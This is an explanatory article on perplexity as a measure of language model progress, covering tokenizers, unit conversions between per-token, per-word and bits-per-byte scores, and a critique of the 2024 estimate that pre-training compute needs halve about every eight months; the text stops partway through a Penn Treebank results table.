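# Perplexity as a measure of language model progress: tokenizers, test texts and the estimated rate

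## Perplexity, tokens and the units of a score

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. The higher the probabilities it gives to the pieces that really come next, the lower the perplexity, so lower is better. Frederick Jelinek and his colleagues introduced the measure in the 1970s to describe how hard a speech recognition task was, and researchers have reported it for language models ever since. Calculating it requires only a text and the model's probabilities, without exam questions or human graders.

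That long record makes perplexity attractive for measuring progress. The best-known estimate of how fast training methods for language models improve, a 2024 fit to 231 models, uses perplexities from papers published from 2012 to 2023. But perplexity is an average over the units of text that a model predicts, and the papers used different units. A model that predicts whole words gets a different perplexity from an equally good model that predicts parts of words. Measuring progress from these perplexities therefore requires knowing how much of their fall comes from better models and how much from changes in the units, the test texts and the training data.

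### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A token is a piece of text, which can be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte (the eight-bit unit in which computers store text). The tokenizer cuts a text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. One tokenizer might keep "tokenizer" whole while another cuts it into "token" and "izer". A model that works on bytes needs a vocabulary of 256 entries. *zip2zip* (2025), a paper on vocabularies that grow while a model is running, reports a trend among commercial models from 32,000 entries to 128,000 and even 200,000.

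To score a model, an evaluator runs it over the test text and notes, at each position, the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Minus the natural logarithm of that probability is the loss on the token, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, a token with probability 1/2 costs 0.69 nats, and one with probability 1/100 costs 4.6. Adding up the costs of all N tokens gives the total loss on the text, T:

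T = −[ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2, given token 1) + … + ln p(token N, given all earlier tokens)]

Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average, which is what people usually mean by "the loss" or "the cross-entropy". Perplexity is its exponential:

loss = T / N

perplexity = exp(T / N)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had faced a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), perplexity is 1 for a model that always gives the right token probability 1, infinite for one that always gives it probability 0, and equal to the vocabulary size for one that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. The perplexity of a model that has learned nothing therefore depends on its tokenizer, and is 50,000 if the vocabulary has 50,000 entries but 256 if the model predicts bytes.

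Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a fixed difference in loss corresponds to a fixed ratio in perplexity. Increasing the loss by 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10.5 per cent, whether it starts at 20 or 200. For the same reason, averaging perplexities directly gives the wrong result. Two documents of equal length with perplexities of 10 and 40 have a joint perplexity of 20, but their plain average is 25. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024), a guide to a widely used evaluation library, gives a formula that sums the losses over all documents, divides by the total number of tokens, and then takes the exponential.

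### One total, several averages

Suppose a model predicts the word "tokenizer" in two steps, giving "token" a probability of 0.02 and then "izer" a probability of 0.5. The whole word then has probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The negative log probabilities of the two steps are 3.91 and 0.69 nats, which add up to 4.61 nats, the same as for a single event with probability 0.01. The total is the same whether we count the word as one event or two, but the average depends on the number of units we divide by. The average is 2.30 nats per token, which is a perplexity of 10, or 4.61 nats per word, which is a perplexity of 100.

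The same arithmetic holds for a text of any length. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 words and 6,000 bytes equally well, each with a total loss of 3,900 nats. The first model's tokenizer, A, cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens, while the second model's tokenizer, B, produces only 1,150 because its entries are longer.

| Unit of averaging | Units in the passage | Loss per unit (nats) | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
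|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, tokenizer A | 1,300 | 3.00 | 20.1 | 0.94 |
| Tokens, tokenizer B | 1,150 | 3.39 | 29.7 | 0.94 |
| Words | 1,000 | 3.90 | 49.4 | 0.94 |
| Bytes | 6,000 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.94 |

The two models gave the passage the same probability, and the first has a much lower token-level perplexity (20.1 against 29.7) only because its tokenizer splits the passage into more tokens. A finer tokenizer divides the same total loss by a larger number of tokens, and most of the later tokens inside a word are easy to predict. The last column divides the total by a quantity that depends only on the text, so the choice of tokenizer doesn't affect the divisor. The notation in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) assigns the number of bytes to the text, and the number of tokens and the vocabulary size to the tokenizer.

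*Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019) states that the amount of information in the test set is the same however one segments it. This claim concerns the probability one model assigns to one text, which stays the same when the evaluator changes the divisor. A model trained with a different tokenizer would usually reach a different total for the same text, and a fair comparison should measure that difference.

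### Converting one score into another

All the conversions follow from writing the total in several ways. Let the text have N tokens, W words, K characters and B bytes. A nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits, so

T = N × ln(subword perplexity) = W × ln(word-level perplexity) = K × ln 2 × (bits per character) = B × ln 2 × (bits per byte)

Any two of these expressions are equal, and solving for the unknown one gives the rule:

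- word-level perplexity = (subword perplexity)^(N/W)
- bits per byte = (N/B) × ln(subword perplexity) / ln 2
- word-level perplexity = 2^((B/W) × bits per byte)
- bits per character = (B/K) × bits per byte

The exponent N/W is the average number of tokens per word, which *From Characters to Tokens* (2025) calls fertility. In the example it is 1.3 for tokenizer A and 1.15 for tokenizer B, and both 20.1^1.3 and 29.7^1.15 come to 49.4.

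Choe and colleagues used the third rule to compare a model they had trained on raw bytes with models that predict words. The benchmark was One Billion Word, a set of shuffled news sentences. Its test set has 159,658 words and 826,189 bytes, or 5.17 bytes per word. Their model scored 0.874 bits per byte, which is 4.52 bits per word, or a word-level perplexity of 2^4.52 = 23.0. A word-based model from 2018 had the same perplexity. An earlier and smaller byte-level model scored 1.033 bits per byte, which corresponds to a perplexity of 40.6, a much larger gap than the difference in bits per byte suggests.

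The second rule is the usual one for subword models. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020), which presents a large collection of English text for training and testing, reports scores in bits per byte. It also gives the count that the rule requires, which is 0.29335 tokens per byte on that collection for the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A loss of 2.5 nats per token on the collection is therefore 0.29335 × 2.5 / 0.693, or 1.06 bits per byte. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues, 2020) reports scores per word instead. Its models predict word pieces from WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, but the paper divides the total loss by the actual number of words so that readers can compare the results with earlier papers.

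Bytes and characters give the same figure for plain English text, because each character takes one byte. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, accented letters and most non-Latin characters take two or more. If 100 of the characters in the example passage were two-byte accented letters, it would have 5,900 characters, and its score would be 0.95 bits per character against 0.94 per byte. Gao and colleagues preferred bytes partly because "character" is ambiguous in Unicode, where one visible letter can consist of several coded symbols. Both units depend on the writing system. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) raises this objection for comparisons between languages, but it matters little for a record of English benchmarks.

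Words are less well defined than bytes. Choe and colleagues count the symbol that ends each sentence as a word and the newline as a byte, while *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) counts the strings between spaces. If the passage in the example had 50 sentences and the evaluator counted an end symbol for each as a word, with the total loss unchanged, the divisor would rise to 1,050 and the perplexity would fall from 49.4 to 41.0. Careful papers state their convention, as *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) does in specifying that it counts spaces and end-of-sentence symbols separately.

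### When a conversion is exact, and when it fails

A conversion is exact under three conditions. Both scores must refer to the same text, byte for byte. The tokenizer must be lossless, meaning that the original text can always be recovered from its tokens. The evaluator must also know the total loss and the number of units, or two figures from which both can be calculated.

Even then the total has one small bias. Most tokenizers could write the same text in several ways, such as "tokenizer" as one token or as two, but they always choose one. The model still gives some probability to the versions its tokenizer never produces. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) points out that this probability is lost, and that summing over all the possible versions is not feasible. The standard total is therefore slightly higher than it would be if every version were counted,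 and the model looks slightly worse than it is. A byte-level model does not have this bias, because a text can be written in bytes in only one way. The conversion formulas still work on the reported total, since they only change the divisor.

Unknown-word symbols cause a bigger problem. Older word-level models had closed vocabularies, and the people preparing the benchmark replaced every word outside the vocabulary with a single symbol. Predicting that symbol means predicting that some rare word comes next, which is far easier than predicting which one. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 words in the example were such symbols, with a loss of 3 nats each, and that the actual words would have had a loss of 10 nats each. The total loss on the original text would then be 350 nats higher, and its word-level perplexity would be 70.1 instead of 49.4. No count of tokens or bytes can recover the missing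 350 nats, because the model never predicted those words. Choe and colleagues had this problem with One Billion Word, where rare words were also replaced. Their byte-level model could have spelled out those words, but the test set no longer contained them. Their conversion is valid for the altered text but doesn't measure how well the model would predict the original.

Other alterations have the same effect to different degrees. Lower-casing removes the need to predict capitals, and deleting punctuation does the same for commas. Sometimes the tokenizer alters the text without anyone noticing, and the published score gives no sign of it. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, a suite of tests for tokenizers, describes three whose vocabularies lacked 32 of the 256 possible byte values, because those bytes did not occur in the sample used to build them. One of the missing characters was the opening curly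 bracket, which is very common in program code. The tokenizers deleted these bytes, so the models never had to predict them, but the score was still divided by the full length of the text. One affected model scored 0.371 bits per byte on code. The same configuration with a complete set of bytes scored 0.399, so the defect lowered the score by about 7 per cent, in the model's favour.

*TokEval* also deals with two choices that formulas in papers tend to leave out. The first arises when a document is too long for the model, which then processes only part of it. The divisor must cover the same part as the total loss, or the score comes out too low. The second is whether to count the bytes of the original text or of the text decoded from the tokens. *TokEval* counts those of the original, because a tokenizer that changes the text would otherwise change its own divisor.

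The most common obstacle is that a paper reports a perplexity without the counts needed to convert it to another unit. If a model scores 20.1 per token and a reader guesses 1.2 tokens per word when the true figure is 1.3, the reader will calculate a word-level perplexity of 36.6 instead of 49.4. A ratio measured on one text may also be wrong for another. *zip2zip* reports that the tokenizer of Llama 3, a model family from Meta, averages 4.6 bytes per token on web pages but only 2.7 on mathematics. Using the web figure for a mathematical text would make the loss per byte about 41 per cent too low. Vocabulary size is not enough to infer the ratio either. Google's Gemma 3 has twice as many vocabulary entries as Llama 3, yet its tokens are slightly shorter on web pages, at 4.5 bytes.

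Current tokenizers also differ by this much. On the same web pages, *zip2zip* gives 4.4 bytes per token for Alibaba's Qwen 2 and 4.7 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Two models that used these tokenizers and both scored 0.94 bits per byte would have token-level perplexities of 17.5 and 21.2.

Changing the unit also does not correct for anything else that affects the total, above all how much preceding text the model could use for each prediction. This hardly mattered for Choe and colleagues, who got 0.87406 bits per byte on their development data when they moved the evaluation window one byte at a time and 0.87413 when they moved it 256 bytes at a time. But the sentences of One Billion Word are short and in random order, so there was little context to lose. The amount of context matters more on benchmarks made of whole articles.

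### From a lower loss to compute saved

Students of progress put up with these complications because a loss can be translated into computation, which an exam score does not readily allow. The link is the scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. (The size of a model is the number of its parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.) Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, use a recent version of a form that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

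loss = E + a × M^(−α) + b × V^(−β)

M is the compute spent per token, which stands in for model size, and V is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants from the fit. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since no model can predict a text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. If one divides a compute budget C optimally between model and data, the part of the loss above E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

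With illustrative values of 0.3 for both α and β, the combined exponent is 0.15, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 0.71. Suppose a better training method lowers the reducible loss by 10 per cent with the same compute. The old method would have needed (1/0.9)^(1/0.15), or about 2.0, times the compute to reach the same loss, so a run that uses the new method has an effective compute of twice its actual compute. If the field finds one such improvement a year, the doubling time of effective compute from better methods is one year.

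The size of the saving depends on what is held fixed. Wang and colleagues compared models that read bytes with models that read subword tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. The byte models reached a lower loss when both kinds had the same number of parameters, but the subword models did when both used the same training compute. The losses could be compared only because they were all measured in bits per byte. This is now the usual choice, although Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute that it treats all tokenizers alike.

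Because the exponent is small, confusing units also causes a large error in estimated compute. The two equally good models in the worked example have losses of 3.39 and 3.00 nats per token. With E set to zero for simplicity and the exponent kept at 0.15, a reader who assumes the tokens are the same will conclude that the second model's method is worth (3.39/3.00)^(1/0.15), or about 2.3, times the compute of the first, when only the tokenizer changed.

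## The 2024 estimate from 231 language models

In March 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and seven colleagues published *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which applied this kind of translation from loss into compute to more than a decade of published perplexities. Most of the nine worked at Epoch (now Epoch AI), which studies trends in AI, or at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Moore's law, the usual hardware comparison, corresponds to a doubling every two years.

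The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later improvements such as better prompting. People still quote it, and it comes first in the list of estimates that opens *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI measured progress on a scale that combines many AI benchmarks and found rates that were higher but "broadly consistent with prior work".

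### Collecting the scores

Ho and colleagues looked for papers that reported perplexity on at least one of three benchmarks: Penn Treebank, which is news text, and WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which are Wikipedia articles. The WikiText benchmarks share one test set, but WikiText-103 has far more training text and a larger vocabulary. Researchers had used all three for years, so old models could be compared with new ones. The search produced a little over 400 models. Most of the scores came from about 200 papers, and the authors scored 25 models themselves with the evaluation library that Biderman and colleagues describe.

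The analysis needs each model's token-level perplexity on the test set, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. About 231 models had all four according to the main text, but 370 according to an appendix. To stop a few papers from dominating the result, the analysis included at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 models according to the main text and about 35 according to an appendix. A separate analysis of the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, uses 103 transformers and 127 other models, or 230 in total. So 231 is probably the number left after all the exclusions, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly.

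When a paper described ten or more models, the 2024 study prioritised those with the lowest perplexity in their category, which papers often print in bold. This is a sensible way to find the best methods of a given year, but it may also favour the most generous evaluation settings if a paper reports the same model under several.

They left out five kinds of model altogether:

- models that look up passages in an external store while predicting (retrieval)
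- models with a cache of recently seen words
- models that someone had compressed or pruned after training
- models that learned from the outputs of another model (distillation)
- models whose design came from an automated search

The stated reason is that such models probably respond differently to additional parameters and data, so one equation would not fit them all. Excluding caches also removes one way for a model to benefit from the test text during scoring. But the five criteria do not include dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps adjusting itself to the test text it has already read. This was common enough that NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public table of benchmark results, marks scores that depend on it with an asterisk.

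### The equation

The starting point is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Ho and colleagues added time to its model term and its data term. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with those above, their preferred version is

loss = a × e^(−g × t) × (P/P₀)^(−α) + b × e^(−h × t) × (D/D₀)^(−β)

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training dataset. P₀ and D₀ are minimum values from the collection and only set the scale. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as models and datasets grow. t is the number of years from a reference date to the model's publication, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink each term. If g and h were both zero, a model from 2023 would do no better than a model from 2013 with the same number of parameters and training tokens.

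The constants a and b have separate values for each benchmark, while the other four coefficients are the same for all three. Separate values are needed because some texts are harder to predict than others, and because WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 replace different numbers of rare words with the unknown-word symbol even though they share a test set. The constants also account for any difference in units that applies to a whole benchmark, but not for differences between papers that used the same benchmark and averaged over different units.

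The equation has no term for E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. The data were too noisy to estimate E, and including it anyway hardly changed the doubling time.

The doubling time follows from asking how much additional data or how many additional parameters would have the same effect as a year of better methods. A year multiplies the data term by e^(−h). Multiplying the dataset by e^(h/β) would do exactly the same, so "effective data" grow at a rate of h/β per year. Effective parameters grow at g/α by the same reasoning. Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, which means that the two growth rates add up:

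doubling time = ln 2 / (g/α + h/β)

The March coefficients are α = 0.068, β = 0.040, g = 0.004 and h = 0.036. They give 0.693 / (0.059 + 0.900) = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published estimate is 8.4 months because it is the median result from repeating the fit on 100 random resamples of the models. The spread of those 100 results gives the confidence interval.

In this calculation h/β makes up 94 per cent of the total, which would mean that almost all progress came from better use of data, but this split is unreliable. Neither g nor h differs significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level, because resamples with a high value for one tend to have a low value for the other. Only their combined effect can be estimated with reasonable confidence. The equation also cannot distinguish between methods that learn more from the same text and a switch to better text, so Ho and colleagues count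 improvements in data quality as part of the progress they measure.

Dividing by such small exponents makes the result sensitive to small changes in them. If h were 0.026 instead of 0.036, the doubling time would be 11.7 months instead of 8.7.

Tokenizers also affect the right-hand side, since D is a number of tokens, but the effect there is tiny. Counting the same training text in 30 per cent more tokens lowers the data term by 1 per cent. On the left-hand side, a 30 per cent increase in tokens lowered the loss in the earlier worked example from 3.90 to 3.00 nats.

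The authors chose this equation from about 90 candidates, which combined 15 forms of the equation with six settings for how strongly the fit pulls coefficients towards zero. They tested each candidate by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The preferred version had a mean squared error of 0.0486, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 nats, or about 25 per cent of perplexity. Without any progress over time, the mean squared error was at least 0.063, which corresponds to a typical error of at least 0.25 nats. Publication date therefore improves the predictions, but differences between individual models are so large compared with one year's progress that the trend is visible only across many models.

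### Two versions of the result

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published a revised version of the paper later in 2024. The revised version has different results from the March version and reports mostly 90 per cent intervals instead of 95 per cent intervals.

| Doubling time in months | March 2024 (95% interval) | NeurIPS 2024 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
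| Combined result of several equations | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| With a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
| With a term for E | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| With all models from each paper, allowing for their similarity | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |

Ho and colleagues explain the changes in an appendix. They reviewed the data again, corrected errors and changed how they combine equations. In March they pooled the ten best candidates, several of which could be the same equation with different settings. For NeurIPS they used each form of equation once, with its best setting, to better represent the disagreement between equations.

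The new way of combining equations has no effect on the preferred equation, so its estimate must have fallen from 8.4 to 6.1 months because of the corrected data. The corrections barely changed the yearly fall in the loss (h rose from 0.036 to 0.038), but they lowered the estimated benefit of additional data (the exponent β fell from 0.040 to 0.030). Each year of progress therefore seemed to be worth more data than before. Changing only β in the March calculation shortens the doubling time from 8.7 to 6.6 months.

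The interval for the preferred equation looks narrower because it is now a 90 per cent interval instead of a 95 per cent one. A footnote gives the new 95 per cent interval as 2.4 to 14.8 months, which is wider than the old one. The combined result's interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months is labelled 95 per cent in the main text but 90 per cent in an appendix. The appendix is almost certainly right, because the footnote gives 0.9 to 24.6 months for the combined result at what appears to be the 95 per cent level, and the abstract describes "around 2 to 22 months" as a 90 per cent interval.

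The NeurIPS version keeps the headline of "approximately every 8 months" but bases it on the combined result instead of the preferred equation. Epoch AI's summary page still gives the March figures, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, so the same headline appears with two very different statements of uncertainty.

A difference of about two months in the doubling time greatly changes the estimated gain. If the doubling time is 8.4 months, better methods increase effective compute 2.7-fold a year; if it is 6.1 months, they increase it 3.9-fold. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the total increase would be about 7,400-fold at the slower rate and 214,000-fold at the faster one. Ho and colleagues give 22,000-fold, which corresponds to a doubling time of 7.5 months, and warn that they did not observe a gain of that size anywhere in their data. They also expect some innovations to help only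 large models and others to stop helping at that scale, which a single rate for all model sizes can't represent.

The method of counting training tokens changed the result more than the data review did. The preferred equation counts the tokens in the training dataset once, even if the model trained on them many times. When Ho and colleagues counted repeats as well, the median fell to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass wherever a paper did not state the number, it fell to 1.7 months, and the interval no longer excluded zero progress. They distrust these versions because repeating data brings diminishing returns and some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the median was 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how they treated papers that did not state the number of passes.

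The revision also weakened the argument against an equation that uses only total compute, without separating parameters from data. In the March version, this equation implied doubling times of one to five months, and its squared error was 0.72, about 15 times that of the preferred equation. With the corrected data, its error is 0.055, against 0.047 for the preferred equation. The NeurIPS text still describes it as far worse than all the others, although the versions that assume no progress predict worse in the paper's table. The theoretical objection remains that an equation based only on compute would predict the same loss for a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as for a model with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens.

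A more direct method is to pick a well-known model and measure how much less compute later models needed to match its perplexity. In March this gave 14.9 months for the level of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from the chip company Nvidia, 5.9 months for GPT-2, and 6.9 months for Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind. The NeurIPS version has only two such comparisons, with results of 11.7 and 16.6 months. Both are slower than the fitted estimate, but each is based on a handful of models, and Ho and colleagues do not rely on them.

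### Ten per cent a year

The authors knew that their perplexities were not strictly comparable. They tried to collect scores from roughly similar evaluations, but papers often omitted the details needed to check. An appendix lists the main sources of variation, with examples of their size. The right-hand column below converts each example into years of progress, using the authors' estimate that perplexity falls by about 10 per cent a year.

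| Source of variation | Example of its effect on perplexity | Equivalent in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data | 8.27 to 5.59 (32% lower) | 3.7 |
| Word pieces instead of words | about 30% lower | 3.4 |
| Undoing the benchmark's word-level formatting | about 10% lower | 1.0 |
| Adapting to the test text during scoring | sometimes about 10% lower | 1.0 |
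| A longer stride | about 10% higher | −0.9 |

Ho and colleagues expect most of these to act as noise. The exception is the switch to word pieces, which they say was probably a one-time change and could exaggerate progress from about the time of the first GPT models. They also concede that researchers may have adopted more favourable evaluation methods over time. In a separate rough calculation, they estimate that longer contexts lowered the loss each year by 10 to 60 per cent as much as better methods did, but they regard much of this as progress in its own right.

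They respond that a year of progress lowers perplexity by around 10 per cent, and that changes in evaluation practice can't plausibly have had that large an effect from one year to the next. Their equation gives a similar figure. If a loss of 4 nats consists of equal model and data terms, it falls by 0.079 nats in a year under the March coefficients, which lowers perplexity by 7.6 per cent.

But the argument has two weaknesses. First, the 10 per cent comes from the disputed scores, so it already includes any fall caused by easier evaluations. Comparing it with the average yearly change in evaluations doesn't remove that part. Second, evaluation methods tend to change in jumps. They may change little in most years and then a lot in one year, when many papers begin to use smaller units. A jump of 30 per cent equals more than three years of the measured progress.

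A jump can distort the estimated rate, depending on which models it affects. Variation unrelated to publication date mostly widens the interval without changing the estimate. If the jump lowers only the later models' scores, the equation has no separate term for it, so the yearly rates include the drop as if it came from better methods, unless the later models' greater size happens to account for it.

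In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues tested whether their estimate depended on models that had trained on benchmark data. They sorted each model by what it had trained on. About 2 per cent had trained on neither the benchmark's training set nor its test set, about 85 per cent on the training set only, and the remaining 13 per cent or so on both. Repeating the fit with only the 85 per cent gave a doubling time of 5.7 months (90 per cent interval 1.7 to 12.6), close to the 6.1 months for all models. The result therefore does not seem to come from test text in the training data of a minority of models, although the interval is wide.

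The sorting also casts doubt on a remark in both versions of the paper that differences in training data should matter little because most of the models learned from a large general collection of text before evaluation. Such a collection would usually contain both the training and the test articles if it included Wikipedia, and neither if it didn't. Some of the 85 per cent may have trained on general text and then on the benchmark, but the figures suggest that most models in the dataset learned from the benchmark's own training set.

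### The vocabulary check

For tokenizers, Ho and colleagues relied on a different kind of check. They added a term to the equation,

γ × ln(vocabulary size)

and let the fit choose the coefficient γ. The reasoning is that a model with a larger vocabulary usually has longer tokens and so a higher loss per token. If papers had moved towards smaller vocabularies over the years, the new term should absorb that part of the fall in the loss, and the doubling time should lengthen. It stayed almost the same, at 8.0 months (4.0 to 17.1) against 8.4 in March and 5.5 against 6.1 in the NeurIPS version. The new term didn't improve the predictions either. The authors took this as some evidence that differences in tokenization do not substantially change their result.

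They also offer an explanation, and it undermines the check. Most papers on a given benchmark used nearly the same vocabulary. The authors give typical sizes of roughly 10,000 for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103, and in their histogram the majority of models on each benchmark fall into a single bar. (The official sizes are 10,000, 33,278 and 267,735, according to Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset*, the page of the company that created WikiText. The figure of 22,000 may be the midpoint of a bar.)

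The constants a and b already account for the differences between benchmarks, so only the variation within each benchmark can help to estimate γ, and there is little of it. For most models, the new term is just another constant. Unless the minority of models with other tokenizers followed a consistent pattern, adding the term would barely change the estimated doubling time, whether or not those models had distorted it.

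The vocabulary-size term probably didn't correct for differences in the unit of the score, because vocabulary size does not determine that unit. Suppose that tokenizer A in the earlier example has 50,000 entries and that two papers use it on WikiText-103 with equally good models. One paper averages over tokens and reports a loss of 3.00 nats. The other averages over words, as Subramanian and colleagues did, and reports 3.90 nats. Both models have the same vocabulary size, so the term gives them the same correction.

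No single value of γ can be right for both papers. To make the token-level score comparable with those of word-level models with 267,735-entry vocabularies, the term would have to offset a difference of 0.90 nats. The logarithms of the two vocabulary sizes differ by 1.68, so γ would need to be about 0.54. For the paper that already averages over words, any γ other than zero introduces an error. If the dataset contains both kinds of paper, the fitted γ will be a compromise that is correct for neither.

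Ho and colleagues write that they collected "token-level" perplexity, which does not make clear how the scores were averaged. The convention on Penn Treebank is an average per word, according to NLP-progress's rules for the benchmark. This is the same as an average per token if a model predicts whole words. But if a model predicts word pieces, "token-level" could mean that Ho and colleagues took only scores averaged over pieces, or that they took whatever perplexity each model's paper reported.

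Recording the unit of each score in the dataset would resolve this. The authors could then convert the scores, add a separate constant for each unit, or repeat the fit with only word-level scores, just as they repeated it with only models that had not trained on the test set. Epoch AI hosts the code and data in a public repository named lm-algorithmic-progress. According to the paper, the fit requires each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size, and the additional checks use vocabulary size and the number of passes through the data. Neither version of the paper mentions a record of the unit. The authors often could not establish how a model had been evaluated, so adding the units would mean going back to the original papers, and some units may no longer be recoverable.

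## Penn Treebank and WikiText scores before 2019

Before 2019, the leading models on Penn Treebank and WikiText predicted whole words, so changes in the unit of prediction explain little of the fall in their perplexities. But the scores still depend on how researchers prepared the text, and much of the improvement came from training an old model design better.

### Preparing the texts

Penn Treebank is a collection of English sentences that linguists annotated with grammatical structure. Its news text consists of 2,499 stories sampled from 98,732 *Wall Street Journal* stories, according to *Multi-cell LSTM Based Neural Language Model* (2018). Language modellers use a simplified version that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues prepared in 2010. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) reports that Mikolov's group put all words in lower case, removed punctuation, replaced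 numbers with "N", marked the end of each line with a symbol, and then replaced all but the 10,000 most frequent words with the unknown-word symbol. The clean-up was not quite complete, since the paper's samples still contain "u.s." and "$ N billion".

Merity and colleagues considered the Penn Treebank text unrealistic and built an alternative, WikiText, from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". They kept capitals, punctuation and numbers, and replaced only words that occurred fewer than three times. WikiText-2 has 600 training articles and WikiText-103 has 28,475, but both use the same 60 articles for testing.

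| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Validation tokens | 73,761 | 217,646 | 217,646 |
| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Unknown words | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

*Progress and Tradeoffs in Neural Language Models* (Tang and Lin, 2018) lists 78,000 tokens in Penn Treebank's test set, rather than about 82,000. The difference is probably the end-of-sentence symbols, because the test set has more than 3,000 sentences. Dividing the same total loss by the smaller count would raise a perplexity of 57 to about 70. Tang and Lin probably still counted the symbols when calculating their scores, because their result for a standard older method (141.5) almost equals the published one (141.2).

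The share of unknown words is also higher in the evaluation text than in the whole corpus. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, counted 11,540 unknown-word symbols in WikiText-2's validation articles, or 5.3 per cent of the tokens, twice the share in the table. The share is probably higher because the vocabulary comes from word counts in the training articles.

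### The effect of merging rare words

With the unknown-word symbol, a model doesn't have to name the rare word behind it. If such words make up a share u of the text, and naming each one would cost an additional c nats on average, then

perplexity on the full text = perplexity on the merged text × exp(u × c)

If the test articles resemble the validation articles, WikiText-2 replaces about 5.3 per cent of their words with an unknown-word token, and WikiText-103 replaces about 0.4 per cent. A model on WikiText-103 therefore has to predict an additional 4.9 per cent of the words. If each of these adds 7 nats, the perplexity is multiplied by exp(0.049 × 7), or 1.41, so a model that scores 40 on WikiText-2's version of the articles would score 56 on WikiText-103's. If the model gave equal probability to each of the 234,457 additional words in WikiText-103's vocabulary, each occurrence would add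 12.4 nats and the score would be 73.

An evaluator can convert a word-level perplexity exactly only when going from a larger vocabulary to a smaller one. The model with the larger vocabulary assigns a probability to every word that the smaller vocabulary lacks, and the sum of these is its probability for the unknown-word symbol. This sum is at least as large as the probability of the word that the symbol replaces, so the perplexity cannot rise.

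Published scores on WikiText-103 are nevertheless lower than those on WikiText-2, because its models learn from about 50 times as much text. In *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016) trained the same kind of model on both and got perplexities of 99.3 on WikiText-2 and 48.7 on WikiText-103. They call the results comparable because the test sets are the same, but the WikiText-103 model had the harder task. Adjusted by the factor of 1.41, the WikiText-2 model's score would be about 140 on WikiText-103's version of the test set, so the additional training text lowered perplexity by a factor of 2.9 rather than 2.0.

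The 2024 study fits a separate constant for each benchmark, which can account for a fixed difference of this kind but not for the same change of method having different effects on different benchmarks. Tang and Lin compared a neural network with a five-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four. The network lowered perplexity from 141.5 to 56.8 on Penn Treebank, a gain of 0.91 nats, and from 152.7 to 32.8 on WikiText-103, a gain of 1.54 nats.

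### The Penn Treebank record

Most models in this period were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997, adds gates that control what enters the summary and what stays in it. The table gives test perplexities for single models that did not adapt to the test text. The figures come from the two papers by Merity and his colleagues and from two later papers, *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) and *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2019).

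| Year | Model | Parameters (millions) | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Five-gram model | 2 | 141.2 |
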